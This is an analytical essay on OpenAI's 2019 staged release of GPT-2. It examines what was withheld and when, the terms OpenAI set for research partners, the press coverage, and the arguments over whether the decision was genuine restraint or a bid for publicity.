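# OpenAI's 2019 Withholding of GPT-2: Restraint or Publicity?

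## What OpenAI held back in 2019 and what is in dispute

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text one word at a time. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, in November, as the last of four releases of increasing size. Supporters cite the delay as proof that an AI developer can restrain itself against its own interest. Critics called the withholding a publicity stunt, and some still do.

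In 2019, OpenAI was a research laboratory in San Francisco that usually published its work. It released ChatGPT, the product most people now know it by, more than three years later.

The dispute resurfaced in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. Three of the seven people named on the GPT-2 announcement later co-founded Anthropic, which can be checked in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of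 Claude Mythos*, dismissed the episode as an old routine and pointed to 2019 as the earlier case. In November, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI were reported to be worried about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### A program that guesses the next word

In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it trained GPT-2 on a single task, predicting the next word from all the words before it. The training text was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages. In the accompanying technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how they collected this text, which they named WebText. They took pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept those whose links had earned at least 3 "karma" (roughly, net approval from other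 users), and removed duplicates and everything from Wikipedia.

A language model of this kind assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying together the probability of each piece given the pieces before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The pieces $s_i$ are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. To generate text, GPT-2 starts with an opening that the user supplies, uses the same calculation to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Each prediction can use at most the previous 1,024 tokens.

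The opening sets the style, so the same procedure can produce news stories, product reviews or poems. This versatility was a large part of why people worried. But OpenAI estimated that the model gave a reasonable sample only about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI picked the published samples by hand and disclosed this in a footnote.

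Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of the model, and OpenAI released the smallest first, in February. They tested all four on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage that a human reader can complete only with a good deal of context. The smallest model got 46% right, the next two 55% and 60%, and the full model 63%, against a previous record of 59%. The model released in February was therefore plainly weaker than the full model OpenAI described, but a word-guessing test is a poor guide to how much weaker it was at fooling a reader.

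### Why nobody can take weights back

OpenAI mainly withheld the weights of the full GPT-2 model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the training text, and the full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights file and a short program to run it can generate text on their own machine without asking the developer.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described in a 2024 report what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model, or train it further on texts they choose, with much less money and skill than training one from scratch requires. They can also run it without the developer seeing what they do. The developer cannot withdraw access, because people who have downloaded the file can pass it on. Hosting sites can still delete their copies. According to the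 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, deletion deters many casual users, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere.

A developer can therefore reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to release it. That is a decent argument for waiting while nobody knows how much harm the model could do. But the argument applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it provides no basis for deciding how long to wait.

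### What came out, and when

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published the technical paper, the smallest model, and the code for sampling text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code, and the weights of the three larger models. But the paper described the design of all four models and how the dataset was built, so an outsider with enough computing power could try to reproduce them.

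*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, gives these dates for the later releases.

| Release (2019) | Model | Parameters as first printed | Parameters as corrected | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 117M | 124M | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | Medium | 345M | 355M | Sample outputs of all four models, part of WebText, a baseline for detecting machine-written text |
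| August | Large | 762M | 774M | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement |
| November | Full | 1542M ("1.5B") | 1558M ("1.5B") | A detection model, an updated report |

The two columns of figures describe the same four models. OpenAI miscounted the parameters at first, and it notes in its public *gpt-2* code repository that the original counts were wrong "due to an error". GPT-2-117M and GPT-2-124M are therefore the same model, a frequent source of confusion in older articles. The correction is less noticeable for the full model because OpenAI kept rounding its size to 1.5 billion parameters, although it used the exact figure of 1558M in its August post.

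OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the February post, and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The purpose was to let people study each model, and the effects of releasing it, before the next one came out. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It may have had stages in mind all along, but it had not publicly committed to any. The term's meaning has since shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to mean giving a model to progressively larger groups of people, whereas OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, each to the whole public.

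OpenAI made an exception for selected partners, sharing the two largest models with them from May. By August, four universities and research centres were studying misuse, detection and bias. Under the standard agreement that Solaiman and colleagues printed, a partner could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication.

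The November release completed the set of weights but did not include everything OpenAI had held back in February. Hugging Face, a company that hosts copies of the model, notes on its GPT-2 page that the training data has never been released as a dataset one can browse. The claim that OpenAI "released GPT-2 in full" is therefore true of the weights but not of the training data. OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights until August 2025.

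### Four questions under one phrase

"Restraint or publicity" sounds like one question with two possible answers. It contains at least four questions:

- Was OpenAI's concern about misuse sincere?
- Was withholding the full model the correct decision, given what people knew in February 2019?
- Did withholding cost OpenAI anything?
- Did OpenAI use the decision to seek attention?

OpenAI's sincerity depends on what its people believed, but whether it was right to withhold GPT-2 depends on the model and the world it would have been released into. An honest belief can be mistaken, and a laboratory that only wants headlines can still withhold something that should stay private. OpenAI made this distinction itself when it stated its concern and added that it was not sure the decision was right.

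Whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2 also depends on when the decision is judged. According to The Decoder, OpenAI released the full model after the feared harms failed to appear. Nobody could have known that in February, and the absence of harm over the next nine months might mean that the model was harmless or that the precaution worked.

Whether withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI anything matters because an act too costly for someone faking a motive is good evidence that the motive is real. Economists call such an act a costly signal. But the lack of a cost doesn't show that a motive is fake. Locking the front door at night costs nothing, and people who do it still want to keep intruders out. If withholding GPT-2 turned out to have been free, or even profitable, OpenAI's staff might still have been worried, though their worry would be harder to prove.

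Attention is the trickiest of the four, because a sincere laboratory could have had good reason to seek it. OpenAI wanted other researchers to start debating publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, delay or keep back when others could misuse the work, and they had to hear about its decision before they could debate it. So even firm proof that OpenAI sought publicity would not show whether it wanted attention for the issue or for itself. It is also quite possible, in any organisation of that size, that different people wanted different things.

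In a look back at 2019, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers saw the withholding of GPT-2 as a deliberate effort to create hype. Many also objected that it made the work harder to replicate and verify. People in AI policy mostly approved. They were glad to see someone try to develop norms for risky research, though some were ready to grant that this particular model was not especially risky. The two groups took themselves to be disagreeing, but they could both have been right, because the researchers were talking about publicity and harm to science while the policy people were talking about setting a precedent.

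Commenting on Mythos in 2026, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, and that he expected the caution to be warranted in this case, in a passage quoted by The Decoder. Both judgements could also apply to GPT-2, but other combinations are possible. OpenAI could have been sincere, wrong about the danger and glad of the coverage, or it could have been calculating and happened to be right about the danger.

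### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence about a motive is easy to collect and hard to weigh, because most of it fits more than one story. The likelihood ratio is a tool for this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival hypothesis is true:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{evidence}\mid H_2)}$$

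The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses this ratio to measure how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over the other. At a ratio of 1, the evidence favors neither hypothesis, however striking it looks.

Suppose, hypothetically, that someone finds a private memo from January 2019, meant only for colleagues, in which OpenAI's staff worry about spam and fake news. Suppose also that a sincerely worried laboratory would leave behind such a memo 60% of the time and an insincere one 12% of the time. The memo is then five times as likely if OpenAI was sincere, so readers should multiply their odds of sincerity by 5, whatever those odds were before. A reader who started at even odds should end at 5 to 1 in favour of sincerity, a probability of about 83%. A sceptic who started at 4 to 1 against should end at 5 to 4 in favour, or about 56%.

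A sincere laboratory would publish a blog post saying it is worried perhaps 95% of the time. An insincere one would do so nearly as often, say 90%, because it wants the publicity. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a reader who starts at even odds would, after seeing the post, put the probability that the laboratory is sincere at about 51%.

Nobody can measure such percentages for a single decision in 2019, and people's guesses will differ. The ratio is still useful because it compares how well a fact fits the theory that OpenAI wanted publicity with how well it fits the theory that OpenAI meant what it said. Multiplying ratios together requires the pieces of evidence to be independent. Ten newspaper articles that all draw on one briefing are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

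The method requires the two hypotheses to exclude each other, as "sincere" and "insincere" do. "Restraint" and "publicity" can both be true, so it makes no sense to ask how strongly a fact favours one over the other until someone has said which of the four questions is at issue. If OpenAI turned out to have worked hard to interest reporters, that would be strong evidence that it sought attention. It would count against sincerity only to the extent that an insincere laboratory would have worked harder at it than a worried one that wanted a public debate.

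## What OpenAI's own documents said and promised

OpenAI published four statements about GPT-2 in 2019: the February announcement, an update to it in May, and new posts in August and November. A report by Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, accompanied the last two. An insincere lab would also publish statements of concern, so these documents are most useful as a record of what OpenAI committed to and whether it followed through.

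### The reasons OpenAI gave in February

In the February post, OpenAI said people might use a system like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that language models, along with earlier systems for faking images, audio and video, were making it cheaper. It did not estimate how much cheaper, and it reported no case of anyone using a language model in these ways.

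OpenAI had a second reason, which did not depend on GPT-2 being harmful. It expected AI researchers to eventually need publication norms, as biotechnology and cybersecurity already did, and hoped its decision would serve as a case study. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". This second reason was respectable, but it meant that hardly anything people learned about GPT-2 could show that the decision was a mistake.

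OpenAI described the plan as "responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces to computer security. In that field, someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes the details after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. GPT-2 had no exact equivalent of a fix. The closest were better tools for detecting machine-written text and a public that trusted text less, and OpenAI could not know how long either would take.

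OpenAI admitted that some researchers were able to reproduce the model and release it. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the implications. A successful replication would refute that argument only if it came so soon that the extra time was useless.

To show that the concern was not new, OpenAI quoted its Charter, a statement of principles published nearly a year earlier. The Charter committed OpenAI to providing public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research, but predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, points to an earlier report, from 2018, on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI staff wrote with academics.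 The report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings for security reasons.

These older texts are better evidence than anything OpenAI wrote in February 2019, because OpenAI had no finished GPT-2 to advertise in early 2018. They make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the worry for the launch, but they are much weaker evidence against the suspicion that it wanted a respectable excuse to publish less. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called this the pretext problem, in which an organisation may overstate a risk to justify secrecy that serves its own interests (Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*). The Charter passage would have been very useful to a company looking for such an excuse, since OpenAI attached no conditions to it.

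Crootof was one of eleven people OpenAI thanked for comments on drafts of the post. Some were insiders, such as OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and John Schulman. The outsiders included the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, the law professor Ryan Calo, and Sam Bowman, an academic specialist in language processing. OpenAI thus consulted people before it acted, although reading a draft is not the same as testing the model or endorsing the decision. Some later commentary was therefore less independent than it looked. Calo, for instance, told the press that the decision made sense to him, in an article that Stanford CIS excerpted as *This AI is so good at writing*.

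### Who said "too dangerous to release"

In the four statements, OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "dangerous" or use the phrase "too dangerous to release", which comes from the press coverage. The day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the phrase to OpenAI in the headline and gave a close variant in the opening sentence. The article's quotations from OpenAI do not contain the phrase. The closest is a sentence about concerns that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

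The headline "too dangerous to release" was an understandable paraphrase of OpenAI's February post. Near the top, OpenAI wrote without qualification that it was withholding the trained model because of concerns about malicious applications. It expressed doubt about the decision only near the end, after the writing samples and a table of benchmark records. A hurried reporter, or anyone who stopped reading halfway, could easily have concluded that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release.

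According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI said afterwards that it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and its concern was more about AI text generators in general. The Next Web still blamed OpenAI for part of the confusion, because the company had sent journalists a single email that mixed news of GPT-2 with the ethics of releasing such systems.

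Proof that GPT-2 was harmless would therefore refute the headline. OpenAI's own claim, that it did not know whether the model was harmful, is harder to refute, but it is also weaker, and any developer could say the same about almost any new model.

### How the plan changed

Shevlane writes that the February arrangement initially looked like a "partial release". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes OpenAI as revising its stance when it introduced staged release in May.

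In the May update, OpenAI also listed for the first time the factors it considered before a release. It looked at how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, and how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model. It also considered evidence of actual use, demonstrations of possible misuse, demand from legitimate users and the advice of outsiders. It judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full model, and thought many others could already train something similar. It did not explain how it weighed the factors against one another, and it admitted it was uncertain about some of them.

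In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model in "a few months". It added that the plan could change because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the large model it was releasing that day.

OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model in November. Its partners' surveys suggested that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the large model's, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the weights would help people building detectors. It also noted that others had released larger language models since August, but wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan" to give the AI community a test case of the complete process.

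Providing a test case was a strange reason to finish the staged release if the delay was meant to prevent harm, because withholding GPT-2 protected very little once people could download larger models elsewhere. Finishing made more sense as a demonstration, which had been OpenAI's second reason all along. In August, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, OpenAI would have to generate its own evidence. A senior OpenAI employee later admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release. In the November post, OpenAI mentioned those models but did not give them as a reason.

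The word "original" also gives OpenAI a little too much credit. It could refer to the May plan, but Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had chosen a staged release and begun it with the smallest model in February. OpenAI had not announced any stages then, so the later wording makes the process look more settled from the start than the public record shows.

### What the partners had to sign

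OpenAI's standard agreement with outside researchers, as summarised by Solaiman and colleagues, limited sharing and commercial use and restricted each partner to a list of approved uses. The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement set a low cap on OpenAI's liability but no cap on the partner's.

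Much of this is what one would expect of an organisation seriously trying to prevent a leak. OpenAI also took the time to negotiate these terms for research that could have embarrassed it. But the agreement let OpenAI veto publication of the evidence that was supposed to inform its own decision. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ever used the veto. Still, a partner who found the model alarmingly easy to misuse would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish, and OpenAI could have cited "safety grounds" to block that finding.

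Access was also narrower than the May announcement implied. OpenAI gave partners the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. Rowan Zellers, who led a University of Washington team that wanted to study machine-written disinformation, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration interface to one of the smaller unreleased models. The researchers could not change how the model picked its words, which they needed to do to imitate an adversary trying to evade detection, so they built their own model. This is one applicant's recollection of one stage of the programme, but it shows that strict terms could push researchers towards the replication OpenAI was trying to delay.

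### Promises and follow-through

OpenAI mostly did what it had promised. Shevlane dates the August and November posts to 20 August and 5 November, so readers can check them against the deadlines.

| Promise | Made in | Did OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the release strategy in public again in six months | February | Yes, six days late |
| Share the two largest models with partners | May | Yes, with four partners named by August |
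| Publish a fuller analysis of social impacts at six months | May | Yes, in the August report |
| Publish its heuristics for release decisions at six months | May | Partly: it described its considerations but gave no decision rule |
| Take the partners' research into account | August | Partly: it cited results from two of the four |
| Release the full model in "a few months" unless findings or misuse changed the plan | August | Yes, eleven weeks later |
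| Keep working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI | November | Probably: the project produced a white paper |

Two of the results were partial. In the November version of their report, Solaiman and colleagues included research from Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute, but described the projects at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin as still under way. OpenAI released the full model without waiting for them to finish. Solaiman and colleagues had also promised to explain the heuristics OpenAI used to make such decisions. They wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and recommended that the field develop principled frameworks, for which they saw an "urgent need".

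The last promise concerned the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. OpenAI had already co-hosted a dinner with it in March. According to Shevlane, the guests failed to agree on whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. The joint project eventually led to six recommendations, which accompany the Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*.

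### Could anything have stopped the final release?

The two conditions that OpenAI set in August, partner findings and malicious use, are the closest thing to a stopping rule in the documents. OpenAI did not specify how bad a finding would have to be, how much misuse it would tolerate, or what it would do if either proved unacceptable.

Researchers at Middlebury, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI reported this in the same post in which it released the full model. In August, OpenAI wrote that research showing how convincing people found machine-written text made it more cautious about releasing language models. But in November it wrote that similar evidence from surveys made it more inclined to release the full model, because that model's text was only slightly more convincing than text from the one already public.

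Both conclusions can be right, since the first is about how persuasive the text was and the second is about how much persuasiveness the next release would add. But OpenAI had not said beforehand that it would judge releases by the added persuasiveness. That test is also biased towards release, because the developer chooses the size of each step. If the steps are small enough, every new model, including the final one, will look only slightly more persuasive than the last.

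OpenAI published one number that could have served as a criterion for release. In August, it estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful in practice. The detector it released in November was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI called too low for the detector to work on its own. Requiring 99.9% accuracy would have prevented the release of the full model that month, but OpenAI had never made this a condition, so it broke no promise.

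If OpenAI had seen serious misuse, it might well have delayed the release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of misuse would affect the "timing" of release decisions, which suggests postponement more than cancellation. They also argued that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate it. But OpenAI had done both on the day it announced GPT-2. By October, outsiders were treating the full model's release as settled, and Crootof wrote that it would come "any day now".

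None of this shows bad faith, but it makes the episode a weaker example of self-governance. In 2019 nobody had an accepted way to measure how much harm a text generator could do, and an arbitrary threshold might have been worse than admitting uncertainty. But OpenAI chose the partners, judged the evidence and set the date, and without a rule fixed in advance, no outsider could have shown that it had broken one. Crootof wanted researchers to agree on principles beforehand because people who weigh risks case by case can favour their own interests without noticing. She also asked whether researchers, an independent board or a government should do the weighing.

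### What a publicity-seeker would have left out

Some passages in the documents fit poorly with the theory that OpenAI only wanted attention. The best example from February is OpenAI's admission that others could reproduce GPT-2, which a laboratory trying to make its model look uniquely powerful had little reason to volunteer. In August, OpenAI made the model look even less unique by disclosing that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it.

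If a sincere laboratory would include such an admission 60% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who started at even odds would raise the probability of sincerity to 67%. These percentages are guesses, but the ratio is probably not much higher, because a shrewd publicity-seeker would expect experts to point out that the model was reproducible and might prefer to say so first.

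More surprisingly, Solaiman and colleagues reported that they had found people discussing possible misuse of GPT-2 on public forums, and that they believed media attention after the launch had caused the discussion. Someone defending a publicity stunt would probably have left out this admission by OpenAI's own staff. But they also reported in the same passage that these people seemed to have little technical skill, so the admission did OpenAI little harm.

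Other passages are of almost no use as evidence for either view. OpenAI ended its February strategy section by inviting readers excited about language models and their policy implications to apply for jobs, and it closed the November post similarly. This shows that it hoped the announcements would attract recruits. But research laboratories advertise jobs all the time, and one worried about misuse would have needed staff to work on it.

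OpenAI's record of keeping its promises is also weaker evidence of motive than it first appears. Nearly all the promises were to publish something or continue a discussion. Keeping them gave OpenAI more chances for press coverage, so a publicity-seeker would have been happy to keep them too. A promise to withhold the full model until detectors reached a stated accuracy would have been a better test, because keeping that promise could have hurt OpenAI.

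The agreement between the documents adds little evidence, for a similar reason. Clark and his colleague Miles Brundage signed all four statements and helped write the report. Two people describing the same decision in public over nine months, with critics watching, will usually be consistent whatever their motives. Private records from before the announcement would be more informative, especially the comments of the eleven people who read the drafts. OpenAI published their names but not their advice.

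## Press coverage and the charge of hype-seeking

OpenAI briefed a handful of journalists on GPT-2 before the announcement and let some of them try the model, when hardly any outside researchers had seen it. Many outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's warnings about misuse were a bid for headlines. Some of their complaints hold up much better than others.

### How the story reached the press

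Before 14 February 2019, OpenAI emailed information to selected journalists under a press embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The Next Web rightly called this "par for the course". Scientific journals send out embargoed papers every week so that reporters can read them carefully without being beaten to the story.

Some of the journalists could also test the model. Reporters at Axios did so, according to the outlet's article *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that a small number of journalists had access to the full version.

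Wired and The Guardian both ran stories about GPT-2 on the day of OpenAI's blog post. Tom Simonite's article in Wired was headlined "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and Hannah Jane Parkinson's piece in The Guardian was headlined "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse". The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton listed both in "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues" (2019), an essay on his site, Approximately Correct. He wrote that within days nearly every news site had its own version, because outlets now paraphrase whatever the first ones run. The number of alarming headlines is therefore weak evidence of how many journalists had looked into the danger themselves.

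The articles were often better than their headlines. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) praised The Verge's coverage as thoughtful and thorough. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a company that teaches and researches machine learning, and had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The Next Web also thought most of the reporting was quite deep.

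Whether OpenAI wanted those headlines is harder to establish. Lipton noticed that the big stories had appeared at the same time as the press release, and thought it likely that OpenAI had deliberately orchestrated the rollout. He was right about that, since an embargo is orchestration by definition. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, went further and wrote on Twitter that "they intentionally blew it up". But an embargo only sets when stories appear, and editors choose their own headlines. The Next Web left the question of intent open, accusing OpenAI of manipulating the press "whether intentional or not".

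The best evidence of intent comes from Clark, the policy director. On launch day, he, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage recorded an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, but OpenAI more or less had. He knew that journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, so OpenAI had offered them a way to write about those risks. OpenAI hoped this would lead to a better discussion, which Clark called a hypothesis.

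OpenAI deliberately put misuse at the front of its pitch, expecting reporters to be interested. Clark volunteered this on the first day, before there was much backlash to answer. By OpenAI's own account, then, the critics who said it had courted the press were right, but that doesn't mean the risk of misuse wasn't real.

### The clickbait charge

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia and taught at Caltech, led the criticism on Twitter. According to Lipton, she accused OpenAI of using "too dangerous to release" claims as clickbait. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, called the launch irresponsible, fear-mongering and a publicity stunt.

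Clark replied to Anandkumar by repeating OpenAI's published worries about impersonation and fabricated news, which could not settle the argument. Anandkumar's charge also had a weakness, because the phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, not OpenAI. This only partly defends OpenAI, which had offered reporters the danger as a story and should have expected them to run it.

The two sides met later that month on a live panel. *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019), from the machine-learning podcast TWIML, presents the panel as an attempt at more nuance than Twitter allows. Askell and Brundage appeared for OpenAI, and Anandkumar was among the critics. According to VentureBeat's summary, Askell and Brundage said OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

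That claim is much more modest than the one in the headlines. It still sets a demanding standard, because the developer must be confident of a good outcome before releasing anything, and few general-purpose tools could meet it on the day they are finished. Anandkumar started from the opposite presumption, telling Axios that the field was "still very far away from the risks" and that it was too early to withhold any research at all. Much of their disagreement was about who should bear the burden of proof, and neither presumption is a sign of bad faith.

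OpenAI could have published the paper and the small model and kept the rest without comment. In the launch-day interview, Brundage pointed out that researchers had often held back code or models before. He said OpenAI's approach was new because it gave misuse as its reason and announced this openly to start a debate. Askell defended OpenAI as being honest about its discomfort with releasing the model, and said that explaining why let people who disagreed see how it had decided.

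One researcher argued on Twitter that DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory, had behaved more responsibly with WaveNet, a program that generates realistic speech, because it had not made a similar show of withholding it, though it could have. Ryan Lowe replied in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that other laboratories might well review their research before publishing it, but nobody outside knew what standards they applied. Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University, disclosed that he had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017.

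OpenAI did not need a press campaign to prevent misuse. Setting an example for other laboratories required some publicity, but an announcement to the AI community would have achieved much of that without coverage in Wired or The Guardian.

### Ordinary research with a large launch

Lipton mainly objected that the attention was out of proportion to the research. He thought the paper was good and probably publishable, but "straight down the middle" of mainstream research, a step he would expect from any of dozens of equally strong groups within a month or two. OpenAI seemed to him to presume that its technology was special, and he asked what withholding it achieved if it wasn't.

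A reader commented that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it hoped to gain a little time and prompt a discussion. Lipton replied that OpenAI had attempted an answer but not given a convincing one, and that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to have a serious discussion of misuse.

Lipton also wrote that OpenAI had used its blog before to push immature work into public view, often by playing up the safety angle. His example was a finding, covered in The New York Times, that a program trained with rewards learns to do the wrong thing if it is rewarded for the wrong thing. This would not have surprised any specialist. A record of such launches would be better evidence of hype-seeking than a single embargo, but Lipton described only one earlier case. He put some of the blame on newsrooms, where journalists under pressure to write more stories treat the blogs of famous laboratories as reliable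 enough.

Howard accepted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, with no leap in method. But he thought academics who dismissed it had missed the point, because they judged papers by technical novelty while other people cared about what a technology might do to them. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Lowe, a specialist, was amazed too. In late 2016 he had searched through the output of his own dialogue system for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. GPT-2's best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns, and Lowe doubted that a colleague shown it the day before the launch would have believed a machine wrote it.

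Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, tried to put a number on the improvement in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). The Gradient is an online magazine about AI. He used perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is about what comes next. For a text $x$ of $n$ words to which the model assigns probability $p(x)$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=p(x)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it scored 17.48, compared with 18.3 for Transformer-XL, a rival model trained specifically on those articles.

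The first gap is enormous, but the second is small. Even on LAMBADA, the choice of measure matters a great deal, because GPT-2 beat the earlier record for accuracy in guessing last words by only four percentage points. Admirers and sceptics could each cite a figure that supported their view. Zelikman also granted Lipton's point that most of the gain came from more data and computing power, but GPT-2's writing could still startle readers even if the science behind it was ordinary.

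Lipton conceded that there might be "an element of truth" on both sides. OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, and he found it plausible that the fake articles had really worried them. He had considered such risks real since 2015, when he trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. His essay is therefore better evidence that OpenAI sought publicity than that it was insincere, although critics could cite it as an exposé of a stunt.

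### Journalists before researchers

Gardner's complaint about access is harder to answer. He wrote that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Shevlane quotes similar tweets, including one from a researcher who thought OpenAI had made the right decision but explained it in the wrong way and to the wrong audience.

EFF argued that the arrangement made the danger hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI had published a list of general risks but nothing close to a rigorous assessment, and independent researchers could neither study those risks in the full model nor look for ways to reduce them. EFF suggested that OpenAI could at least have hosted a discussion between the journalists and outside experts. This would have taken little effort and might have improved the headlines.

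OpenAI had given researchers some access. It had sent drafts of the announcement to several academics, released the small model and published hundreds of unselected samples from the full one. Lowe noted that OpenAI had also disclosed how many attempts each showpiece text took, which he had rarely seen in other papers, including his own. He still wanted to know how many different prompts OpenAI had tried. If a laboratory tries fifty prompts and prints the results of the best eight, even accurate attempt counts for those eight would not show that it had left out the other forty-two.

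Sam Bowman of New York University, who had read a draft, told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI had evidently consulted at least one person who disagreed with it.

But a draft does not give access to the model. OpenAI could have let researchers try the model under the same supervision as reporters without risking the release of its weights, so fear of misuse does not explain why journalists came first. A wish for coverage easily explains it, as does thoughtlessness in a team that was trying this for the first time. By the time of the TWIML panel, OpenAI was saying that it had considered a partnership programme for vetted researchers. It announced one in May, three months after first impressions had formed.

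### Was the danger exaggerated?

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected on Twitter in a post he labelled as a joke. He wrote that every new human could potentially generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should therefore stop making babies. The serious point is that the possibility of misuse isn't enough reason to withhold something, because otherwise nobody could release anything.

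OpenAI's concern, however, was scale. People who write fake posts need wages and sleep, which limits how much they can produce. Brundage said on launch day that he was impressed by both the coherence of GPT-2's text and the superhuman rate at which it could produce it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, replied more generally in a conversation with two of LeCun's colleagues at Facebook, which Axios quoted. He said the designers of Twitter and Facebook had not considered that their seemingly innocuous platforms might change democratic debate, "and now we're paying the price".

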